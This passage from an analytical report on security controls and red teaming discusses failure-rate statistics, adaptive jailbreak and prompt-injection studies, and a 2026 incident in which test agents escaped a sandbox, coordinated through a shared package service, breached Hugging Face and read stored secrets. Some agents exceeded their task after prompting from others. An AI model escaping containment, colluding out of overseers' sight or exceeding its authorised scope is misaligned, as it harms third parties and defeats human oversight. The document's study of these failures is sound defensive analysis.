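These conditions do not show how likely a failure is. A control against meteorites could have a clear purpose, a good test, a conscientious owner and a date in the calendar. The company still has to ask how likely the failure must be for the control to pay for itself. It may also want its own version of adequate protection: a short list of outcomes, such as losing all the backups, that it will pay to prevent without that calculation. Managers will be tempted to add their own worries to the list, so additions should probably require the board's approval.

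Suppose the cap is two hours of computing a day, and an employee justifies it by saying that if an agent gets out of the sandbox on a Friday evening and the alarm fails, the cap will limit what it can do before staff return. Between six on Friday evening and eight on Monday morning, an agent could use 62 hours of computing on one machine without the cap, but at most eight with it, because the allowance resets at midnight. The team can test this by switching off the alarm on a copy of the system, opening a gap in the sandbox and leaving a harmless program running outside over a weekend. It may well find that the program ran for the full 62 hours, because the cap counts only jobs that start inside the sandbox. If so, a spending limit on the company's whole computing account would restrict an escaped agent better, and would not stop agents' long but legitimate jobs every day as the cap does.

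## How many attacks red teaming leaves unfound

Each successful test attack adds a threat to the company's list. If red teaming found nearly all the attacks that matter, the company could with some confidence remove any control that answers no named threat, since it would probably be useless. Removing such controls is much riskier if many attacks remain unfound. Statisticians can estimate what a search has missed, but their estimates depend on the real attacker searching the way the testers did.

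### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose the team sends a test agent 3,000 emails with hidden instructions and the mail filter stops them all. If the filter lets through a share *p* of such emails, the chance that it stops *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher failure rate, the team would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. After 3,000 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

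Even a failure rate of 0.1% lets 20 attacks through each year if strangers send the company 20,000 such emails. The team would need three million clean trials to lower the bound to one in a million. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), an IBM architect's design for companies that let AI agents act on their own, applies the same rule to violations that should never happen. Goujon adds that a clean result covers only the scope the team tested.

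The rule also works for tests of a model's behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for models that wrote about failing on purpose. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, records that the monitor found none. If the transcripts are independent, the upper bound on the rate of such transcripts is about 0.11%. But the bound covers only the models of that time, and only intentions that a model writes down and the monitor recognises. AISI acknowledges that models might have underperformed in ways its monitors can't detect.

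### Counting kinds of attack

Red teams usually find attacks, so the company also needs to know whether they are still finding new kinds. By the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next successful attack is of a new kind is about *f*₁/*n*, where *n* is the number of successful attacks so far and *f*₁ is the number of kinds that testers have seen exactly once.

Suppose the testers sort 2,000 successful attacks into kinds, and 12 kinds appear only once. The estimated chance that the next successful attack will be of a new kind is then 12/2,000, or 0.6%. If one of the 2,000 were removed at random, there would be a 0.6% chance that it was the only attack of its kind, and so would look new compared with the other 1,999. The next success is in nearly the same position as the removed one, so its chance of being new is about the same.

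The 0.6% is a share of future successes, not a count of missing kinds. One missing kind could account for all six successes in every thousand, or hundreds of much rarer kinds could account for them together. Ecologists, who use the same mathematics to count species, estimate the minimum number missing by squaring *f*₁ and dividing by twice the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If six kinds appeared twice, at least 144/12 = 12 kinds are probably still missing. The estimate doesn't measure how much damage any of them could do.

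The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind of attack. If the team treats every wording as a separate kind, all 2,000 successes are unique and the estimate is 100%. If it groups them all as "prompt injection", the estimate is zero. For decisions about controls, it makes sense to count two attacks as the same kind when the same controls would stop both.

### Attackers who search differently from the testers

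Marcel Böhme, a software security researcher, applied this mathematics to fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it large numbers of automatically generated inputs to look for errors. His paper *STADS* (2018) treats testing as the discovery of species, where a species might be a path that an input takes through the code. Developers who have found no errors still want to know the residual risk, the chance that the next input would expose one. An input that exposes an unknown error counts as a new species, so the chance of finding any new species is an upper bound on the chance of finding a new error. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that developers can use the Good-Turing estimate to calculate this bound even if a whole fuzzing campaign has found no errors.

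After 100 hours of one fuzzing campaign, Böhme's estimate was about two new paths per 100 million inputs. At that rate, a fuzzer that tries 1,000 inputs a second would still find a new path about every 14 hours, so a tiny risk per input can add up to a large one over a weekend. The estimate was unstable, sometimes changing by orders of magnitude within seconds.

A bigger problem for security is that the bound applies to the next input the fuzzer generates, while an adaptive attacker, who studies a defence and changes method in response, may send something quite different. In MIRI's example of a program with extremely rare bad inputs, a billion random tests without a failure would correctly put the failure rate for random inputs below three in a billion, but would not protect against an adversary who can construct a bad input.

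Fixing what the testers found also changes the mix of attacks. In the Good-Turing example, new kinds made up only 0.6% of expected successes because the old kinds still worked. If the company blocks every kind on its list, every further success will come from a new kind, and an attacker who would have used an old kind will put more effort into finding new ones.

The estimate can also miss attacks that only an attacker more capable than the testers would think of. If ecologists trap insects only at night, they may eventually catch every nocturnal species many times. *f*₁ will then be zero, and the estimate will correctly predict no new species in the next night's trap, although hundreds of butterfly species may be flying by day. Similarly, a red team that keeps rediscovering the same attacks may have run out of ideas while many attacks remain unfound. More testing by the same people won't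 show whether this has happened.

### Forecasting from near misses

A language model can refuse a request 999 times and comply on the thousandth, so a test that samples one answer per question can easily miss the failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then predicted failures that had not yet appeared by extrapolating how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of queries increases.

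In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the pattern the researchers found, it shrinks by about the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 1 in 460, for 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 for 100,000. The real method fits this trend to the ten highest values in the test set.

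Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for the single worst query, some of which used only 100 test queries, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the most dangerous ones. The team also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, and their forecasts of the worst-case probability were off by an average of five percentage points.

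This improves on counting failures because it can warn developers about a problem before anyone has seen it. It helps most with the risk that comes from scale. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%, although no single query looks dangerous. But the method assumes the later queries come from the same source as the test queries. In the misuse experiments, a language model wrote all the queries, and the simulated adversaries did not adapt. The researchers say real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model, and leave this for later work.

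Research in 2026 has reduced the number of samples needed to measure rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples for a given query, by sampling from deliberately less safe versions of a model and correcting for the difference. Ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 clean answers to get the 3/*n* bound that low. The results still depend on where the queries come from. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models consume extreme amounts of resources, which is one of the few behaviours that the company's computing cap might limit. The estimates varied substantially with the set of prompts the researchers assumed.

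### Tests with determined attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, reports tests of 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but they usually used a fixed set of old attacks or automated attacks not designed for that defence. Attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

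Two of the defences let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. Another failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about how it worked, and 95% of the time against one who knew everything. A tester who saw no failures in 300 trials of the fixed attacks could have used the 3/*n* rule to report a failure rate of at most 1%. The calculation would have been correct, but a serious attacker would have succeeded at least 70 times as often against any of these defences.

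Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of cases, automated search broke 69% and the humans collectively broke all of them, so a tester relying on that search alone would have missed the other 31%. The results don't show which defence is best or how often an ordinary criminal would break a deployed system, because the researchers gave themselves plenty of computing power, usually attacked one defence at a time, and used different benchmarks for different defences.

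Two other competitions tested AI agents that can use tools. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran the first with AISI and several developers in March and April 2025, offering $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the results, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) covers the second.

| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
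|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |

The similar rates in the last row do not show that security stayed the same, because the models and tasks changed and the later competition used only indirect attacks, which hide instructions in material the agent reads. In 2025, participants could also attack directly in chat, which worked in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for indirect attacks. Participants successfully attacked every model in both competitions. In the 2026 report, success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

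Even a 0.5% success rate is high if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 200 of them would give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 would give more than 99%. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from failures and some scenarios are harder than others. But the calculation still shows why limiting repeated failures can be valuable, whatever the attack is. The company's computing cap is a clumsy way to do this because it limits hours instead of attempts.

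Gray Swan now holds its public competition repeatedly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the developer Reflection, lists rounds from late 2025 to August 2026. It also describes a three-week bounty as the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far.

AISI measures how long an expert needs to defeat a system's safeguards. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, and by December 2025 they had found one in every system they tested. For requests about biological misuse, they defeated one system's safeguards in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. Another system, released six months later, took them more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new attack. AISI attributes progress like this to added safeguards, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

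These figures compare two systems in one of the best-defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of AISI's red team, gives times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

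Two months later, the research organisation FAR.AI compared AI models by the cost of breaking them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack FAR.AI ran. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) had reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Both reports can be right, because people use "jailbreak" for anything from a single forbidden answer to a method that works reliably across many requests.

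### Whether the breaks count against listing and fixing

Someone who distrusts threat lists can point out that skilled people keep finding attacks that earlier testers missed. AISI's seven-hour attack was new, even though the system's developer had strong reasons to look for it first. The 12 defences in the study by Nasr and colleagues looked nearly perfect until testers put more effort into attacking them.

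Pruners can reply that the rising effort is what we should see if listing and fixing works. Testers broke the easier system with a publicly known weakness but had to invent an attack for the harder one. FAR.AI's results also support this reply, because the weak models lacked protections that other developers had already built. Its proposed minimum standard consists entirely of defences that developers already use in their products. Making models smarter has not replaced this work. Using data from the 2025 competition, AISI found that general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

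The competitions also give some support to the idea that attacks fall into a manageable number of kinds. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. A single attempt broke between 20% and 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and most models failed in nearly all scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts. The attacks also worked on two models that were not in the competition. The 2026 report found strategies that transferred across 21 of its 41 scenarios. A list of attacks found on one model can therefore be useful for testing the next.

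On balance, the evidence shows that fixing known attacks makes the next one harder to find, but not that few remain. A developer can raise the time needed to break a system from ten minutes to seven hours without learning whether ten attacks remain or ten thousand. The extra effort may be what matters against ordinary criminals, since they can move on to an easier target. An AI agent already inside a company has less reason to move on, and seven hours of human effort may be a poor guide to how long it would need. Attacks can also become easier to find again. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

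In all of these tests, people attack models or their safeguards. If the adversary is a model, it could hold back during a test, and the red team would then miss attacks the model could carry out.

### When the threat list sets the red team's scope

A company can also limit its red team by telling it what to test. In Goujon's design, a matrix lists nine threats to AI agents against six main countermeasures. The matrix sets the minimum scope of a quarterly red team exercise and the scope of the document in which managers formally accept the remaining risk. Goujon notes that a threat missing from the matrix is missing from both.

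Suppose the company gives its red team the three threats from its tracing table: malware from a hidden instruction, a forged invoice and an escape from the sandbox. After a month, the testers report that they could not carry out any of them. The report covers every threat in the table, so both look complete to managers. But neither covers an agent that edits its own permissions, because nobody listed that threat and so nobody tested it.

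Goujon's matrix improves on most lists by including two threats for which none of the six countermeasures is strong: an employee who uses a valid key to approve a malicious policy, and a compromised model supplier. He includes them because people can work on a gap they can see. But the matrix has no separate entry for an agent that persuades an employee to enter a false account number, so a team that tests only the minimum might never try that attack.

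The design's measure of success has a similar weakness. The goal is to block more than 99% of the undesirable acts in a labelled set of attacks that testers replay, but Nasr and colleagues found that good results on fixed sets like this could be badly misleading. Goujon's work is conceptual and reports no measurements, so nobody yet knows how well the design would work for a company that followed it.

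The company could reduce the problem by giving some of its testers a goal instead of a method. Testers told to "get a customer's record out of the building by any lawful means" would be free to look for attacks that the list omits. The word "minimum" in Goujon's design permits this, but testers with a fixed budget and nine compulsory threats may have little time left for it.

Two teams working separately can also roughly estimate how many attacks both have missed. If one team finds 20 kinds of attack, the other finds 15, and 10 appear in both sets, the second team has found half of the first team's attacks. If it is equally likely to find any attack, its 15 are about half of the total, so the total is about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five are missing. This works only if the teams search independently. If both start from the same matrix, all 15 of the second team's attacks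 might also be in the first team's set. The same calculation would then give a total of 20 and nothing missing, however many attacks lie outside the matrix.

### Comparing test results with later attacks

The most direct way to measure how much red teaming misses is to check how many real attacks the testers had already found. Before deploying a system, a company would seal a dated copy of its red team's findings. For the next year, it would record every real attack it detected. People with no stake in the result would then sort these attacks into those that testers had carried out, those that were on the threat list but had not worked in tests, and those that nobody had listed. The company would have to define in advance what counts as the same kind of attack, or the judges could make almost any attack look familiar.

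If testers had already found 31 of 40 later attacks, the share would be 78%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 88%. A single company may not see 40 distinct attacks in a year, so several companies would probably need to pool their records. One dramatic case, such as the escape of OpenAI's models from their sandbox in July 2026, can't settle the question.

The count has to include attacks that failed. If developers fixed everything the testers found and only successful attacks were counted, the share that testers had found would be zero, and good testing would look useless. Attacks that nobody detects would make the measured share too high, because unfamiliar attacks are probably harder to notice. Judges should also report the most harmful attacks separately, since finding 39 minor attacks does not make up for missing a disastrous one.

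Gray Swan's recurring competition could provide an early version of this measurement. Researchers could sort the successful attacks from the April 2026 round into kinds, use the Good-Turing estimate to predict what share of August's successful attacks would be of new kinds, and compare the prediction with the actual share. If they predicted 1% and found 15%, the gap would give some idea of how far off the estimate can be when attackers adapt and models change.

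For AI adversaries, the trend matters more than any one figure. If testers keep anticipating at least 95% of later attacks as models become more capable, and the few they miss do little damage, the company can rely mostly on its list of named threats. If the share falls with each new generation of models, controls that don't depend on predicting the attack become more valuable.

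## Whether recent failures were unforeseeable or only unlisted

Until somebody seals a red team's findings and compares them with later attacks, the best substitute is investigators' yearly figures on what caused real breaches. These figures give a rough idea of how often attackers use something the defenders could not have listed.

### How ordinary breaches begin

The 2026 edition of the telecoms company Verizon's yearly review of data breaches covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). In 31% of breaches, the attacker got in by exploiting a software flaw, up from 20% in the previous edition. Abuse of login details fell from 22% to 13% (Infosecurity Magazine, *Verizon DBIR*). Verizon (2026) noted that flaws had overtaken stolen logins for the first time in the review's 19 years.

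The 31% includes breaches through flaws that the software's maker had already fixed, so it is only an upper limit on the share that began with a zero-day. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes a list of flaws that it knows attackers have exploited. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of these, down from 38%, according to Infosecurity Magazine. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blame the rise in exploited flaws more on slow patching than on AI. A breach was foreseeable if it used a flaw that CISA had already listed and the organisation had not fixed.

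The 13% counts only the attacker's first step. Credential abuse appears somewhere in 39% of breaches, according to Passwork, which sells password software.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, sees a similar pattern. Exploits began 32% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025 and were the most common way in for the sixth year running, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). In cloud systems, SecurityWeek reports, exploits accounted for only 6%, compared with 23% for voice phishing, in which a caller tricks an employee, and 16% for stolen credentials. The full report, Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures still. Mandiant did not regard 2025 as the year when breaches became the direct result of AI.

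These figures partly support the pruners. A company that patched published flaws promptly and protected its logins would stop many of these attacks, and it could name a threat for each control. But human attackers have little reason to use a zero-day on a company that has left a published flaw unpatched. They may switch to rarer methods once the easier routes close, which is consistent with Herley's argument. Zero-days may also become more common.

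### What models can find and exploit

In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic started giving selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. A month later, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, according to a SecurityWeek headline. The two numbers measure different things, since most flaws never lead to an attack, but they suggest that attackers had been using only a tiny fraction of the flaws that existed.

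Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, which produced 23,019 findings. Techzine reports that independent security firms checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 90.6%. The rate could be lower for the rest, because Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most serious.

It is less clear how much of this is due to better models. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, the research group Epoch AI concluded in June that models had become much better at building attacks, but that nobody could tell how much they had improved at finding flaws, because spending on the search had surged at the same time. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic would not release details and that almost none of the flaws had been patched.

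Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox while testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times the number an earlier Anthropic model had found in version 148, according to CyberScoop. David Shipley, quoted in Beauceron Security's *Claude Mythos signals a new era in AI-driven security* (2026), said that a skilled human could have found everything Mythos found. If he is right, all 271 flaws were unlisted rather than unforeseeable. But nobody had found them, even though browsers get more expert attention than most software. Having skilled people look harder would help, but the number of such people limits how much they can find.

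Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew that the maintainers had fixed 629 of them, or 12%. Some reports were recent, and some maintainers may have fixed a flaw without telling Anthropic. Still, a defender can now have a much longer list of known weaknesses without being much safer.

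The delay matters more if models can quickly turn a known flaw into a working attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 898 tasks based on real flaws in ordinary programs, a browser component and the Linux kernel. An agent receives the software, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must use the flaw to obtain a secret value it could not otherwise reach. With two hours per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17%), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%), and Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, on 15. Turning on standard defences reduced the success rates substantially but not to zero.

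By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported success rates of 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.4% for Astra. These may not be strictly comparable with the May results, because OpenAI used its own test set-up and reported the best score at any level of effort. A separate test by the security company Irregular uses real systems with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol solved 17% of the hard tasks and Astra solved 39%, but neither solved any in the top category.

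### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym left an isolated environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later published what its staff had seen and decided. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they could all use an internal service that supplied software packages, and some began leaving messages for one another there.

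| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no wider response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–6 July | The package service failed under the agents' traffic, and responders found signs that somebody had taken control of it | They took it offline, revoked credentials, blocked the known routes and rebuilt it |
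| 7 July | No new alert | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving internal accounts | Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

By 8 July, a day after the restart, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI linked it to the agents on 20 July.

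According to OpenAI, responders knew by 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face, that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way into the network. But the leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. They treated the problem as a compromised server and fixed it on that basis.

The delay on 19 July also gave agents time to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, less than three hours after the alert. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets out a new rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If responders had followed this rule on 19 July, they would have stopped the test about two hours before the agents read the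 secrets. Staff knew the alert on 27 June was not false, so they would probably have stopped the test then too if they had classed the alert as severe and followed the rule.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on the main message board and about 700 took part in the attack. METR did not examine how OpenAI detected or responded to the activity. The account of the warnings therefore comes from OpenAI, which hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings.

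Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

### Which failures somebody could have listed

Security engineers would recognise several of the failures. The package service had internet access so that it could fetch software, and agents that were meant to have no internet access could use the service. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned in 1975 that anything users share is a possible path between them. OpenAI had also named the threat, writing that the controls around its test environment were meant to address unauthorised outbound traffic, among other risks.

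Many agents also shared a login that let them write to the service, so they could leave messages there without exploiting any flaw. When an agent found a way to turn that login into administrator access, separate sandboxes were little help.

Staff also investigated an alert correctly but did not act on it. A team can easily test whether an alarm goes off and forget to test what happens next. It would be better to trigger the alarm without warning and see whether the person on duty stops the agents. Timing may also have mattered, since 27 June and 4 July were Saturdays, 19 July was a Sunday, and the intrusion at Hugging Face ran from a Saturday to a Monday. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face promised that a severe signal would now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

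Other parts of the incident were newer. The agents found and used several flaws unknown to the software's makers, both in the package service and at Hugging Face. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. The company had named a threat and tested its control, and the control still failed, as people who distrust lists predict. After staff blocked the known routes, agents that were only trying to pass a test found another one through the same service within two days. This is an example of the nearest unblocked strategy.

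Part of the attack could still have been foreseen, even though the flaws were unknown. An entry such as "an agent reaches the internet through a flaw in the package service" would have been specific enough to test, like the company's entry on sandbox flaws. The team could have given a test agent control of the service and checked what it could reach from there. By late May, writing that entry would have taken little foresight, because agents had already reached the internet that way.

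The cooperation among agents is harder to classify. OpenAI calls this the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorisation. Agents with different tasks divided the work and shared what they found, so a weakness that was useless to one could help another. They also influenced one another's judgement. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task and paused, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. Others refused to take part. A threat model that covers only what a single agent would do misses both effects.

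Somebody could have suspected that agents might cooperate, since OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool. A team could have tested this by leaving a harmless note in the package service and watching whether any agent replied. Predicting that hundreds of agents would organise a joint attack would have taken more imagination, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI predicted it.

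The ExploitGym paper, which appeared in May, gives some evidence of what could be foreseen before the event. Wang and colleagues expected agents to cheat, so they had another AI agent check whether each solution used the intended flaw or a shortcut. OpenAI's version of the test left out this check. The paper also shows that GPT-5.5 solved 22 of the 193 Linux kernel tasks, which required breaking out of a sandbox. The researchers did not predict that agents would leave the test environment and attack another company, but anyone who read the paper had good reason to list sandbox escape as a threat from the next model.

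### Why the production safeguards were off

OpenAI's customers use its models behind several safeguards that were missing from the test, and OpenAI says some of them would have flagged the agents' activity. The safeguards were missing for different reasons, but OpenAI removed none of them for failing to answer a named threat. The case is therefore not clear evidence against pruning controls that answer no named threat.

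| Safeguard | Why the test ran without it | Would it have spoiled the measurement? | What OpenAI found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block hacking requests | OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability | Yes, by blocking the test itself | They would have flagged the test's outputs as unsafe |
| Production instructions and software around the model | Research tests used simpler ones | Unclear | They can cut attacks on out-of-scope systems more than a hundredfold |
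| A second model that reviews risky actions | OpenAI had not extended it to the test | Perhaps slightly | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked |
| Monitors that read the agents' written reasoning | Monitoring had focused on other work, especially internal coding | No, if they only raise alerts | They would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |

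The explanation is convincing for the classifiers. Developers learn little from a test of how well a model can attack software if a filter stops the model from trying. Wang and colleagues had openly disabled safeguards for the same reason two months earlier. The classifiers would also have been of little use as an alarm. They would have flagged nearly everything in a hacking test, including the work that OpenAI had asked for, so an alert would not have shown which agents had left the test.

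The reasoning monitors, by contrast, could have run without affecting the measurement of ability, because a monitor that only reads and raises an alert doesn't change what the model can do. OpenAI says its monitoring had focused more on internal coding than on research. The monitors seem to have been missing because nobody had extended them to cover this test. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone reviewed them and pruned them for answering no threat.

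OpenAI probably overestimates how well the safeguards would have worked. It calls some of the results preliminary, and its estimate of more than a day's warning is for the monitoring system it was running after the incident. It had also used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. Even with a perfect monitor, somebody would have had to respond to the alert by stopping the test, and nobody had done that after the June alert.

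A tracing table like the pruners' might have exposed the problem. OpenAI's team could have written down the threat "an agent attacks systems outside the test" and crossed out each control it planned to switch off or had never switched on. That would have left the sandbox, the limits on network traffic and an alarm with no fixed response. The team could then have kept the classifiers off and added the monitors. The incident therefore supports tracing controls to threats before removing them, even when the removal is temporary and has a good reason.

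Hugging Face had the opposite problem with the same kind of safeguard. When its staff tried to analyse the attack using commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The Stack reports that the staff used an open-weight model on their own machines instead. If a filter cannot distinguish investigators from attackers, someone has to arrange an exception for investigators before an emergency.

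### A named threat for the computing cap

The incident also suggests that agents given a lot of computing to work on tasks they can't solve may turn to forbidden methods, a threat that the company's computing cap might answer. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of these may be impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they could reason for longer, and it had let some of them reason for far longer than its customers can. The agents rarely gave up, and when the permitted methods failed, they tried others.

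An employee could now write down the threat "an agent stuck on an impossible task keeps going until it finds a way outside the task". The team can test this by giving agents impossible tasks on an isolated copy of the system, with time limits of one, two and ten hours, and placing a harmless decoy where the agents are not supposed to go. If many more agents reach the decoy with ten hours than with two, the team has a reason to cap running time and a basis for choosing the cap.

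The evidence for the cap is still weak. Harder tasks often involve longer reasoning, so difficulty may explain part of the link. The company's ordinary jobs may also be nothing like a hacking test. A cap on each agent does less when agents can share notes, because a new agent can continue where a capped one stopped. The team should therefore run the test with and without a shared folder. It should also try letting agents report that a task is impossible, which might remove the problem without interrupting long jobs that are going well. OpenAI is now training its models to recognise broken tasks and stop.

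### An ordinary failure or a warning shot

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that a security engineer should read the incident as an operational failure. OpenAI ran models good at attacking software in an environment not designed for hostile code. Browser makers have long assumed that attackers will eventually get out of a sandbox, and plan for what happens next. Horatau thinks almost every ability that OpenAI attributes to the models also depended on their environment. He points out that the clean-up was incomplete too, and that on 19 July another internal model gained administrator access with key material that agents had left behind.

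OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It concludes that, without proper safeguards, very capable agents can now get around technical controls, cooperate through unapproved channels and do dangerous things that no human directed. It expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. In the security lessons of its technical report, OpenAI tells organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction or proceeds one step at a time. Agents can combine weaknesses that look minor individually.

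The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. OpenAI accepts that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that basics such as least privilege matter as much as ever. It designed its new test environments on the assumption that any single machine or service may be compromised through an unknown flaw, which Horatau says OpenAI should have assumed all along. They disagree about whether good ordinary practice would have been enough, and this is the disagreement that matters for pruning.

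Horatau is persuasive about the test environment. His argument is weaker for Hugging Face, which was running a real service, not a badly designed test. The agents first got in there with login details that users had exposed on the internet, as is common in ordinary breaches, but they then found new flaws to get further. However, the speed with which agents escaped again after the July repairs is less impressive because staff had left the repaired service within their reach, which gave them a familiar place to search.

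GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the same tests, yet an unreleased research model drove most of the intrusion, which suggests that the environment alone doesn't explain what happened. But the research model had trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded working around restrictions. The models may therefore have differed more in what they had learned to try than in what they were able to do.

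OpenAI's later results also suggest that greater ability alone does not cause such incidents. OpenAI reports that in a test based on the incident, Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of runs without production safeguards, while the more capable Astra did so in none. However, OpenAI designed this test after studying the incident, so good results may not carry over to different situations. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that outside testers saw Astra attempt simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software, sometimes continuing after it asked for permission and received no answer.

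Three experiments could show more directly who is right. Researchers could run the same models, with the same safeguards off, in an environment built to the standard Horatau describes, with no shared service or login. If no model escaped in thousands of independent runs, most of the blame would belong to the original design. Repeated escapes through new flaws would support OpenAI's reading.

They could also put older models into a copy of the original environment. If models from a year earlier also escaped, the environment was weak enough that the newest abilities hardly mattered.

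Skilled human testers who know nothing about the incident could spend a week with the access the agents had and write down every route they find or suspect. If they listed the package service on the first day, the attack was foreseeable, and a better list with somebody responsible for acting on it might have prevented the breach. If they missed the route, the company would have more reason to pay for controls that don't depend on anyone predicting the attack.

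## Whether another layer adds protection

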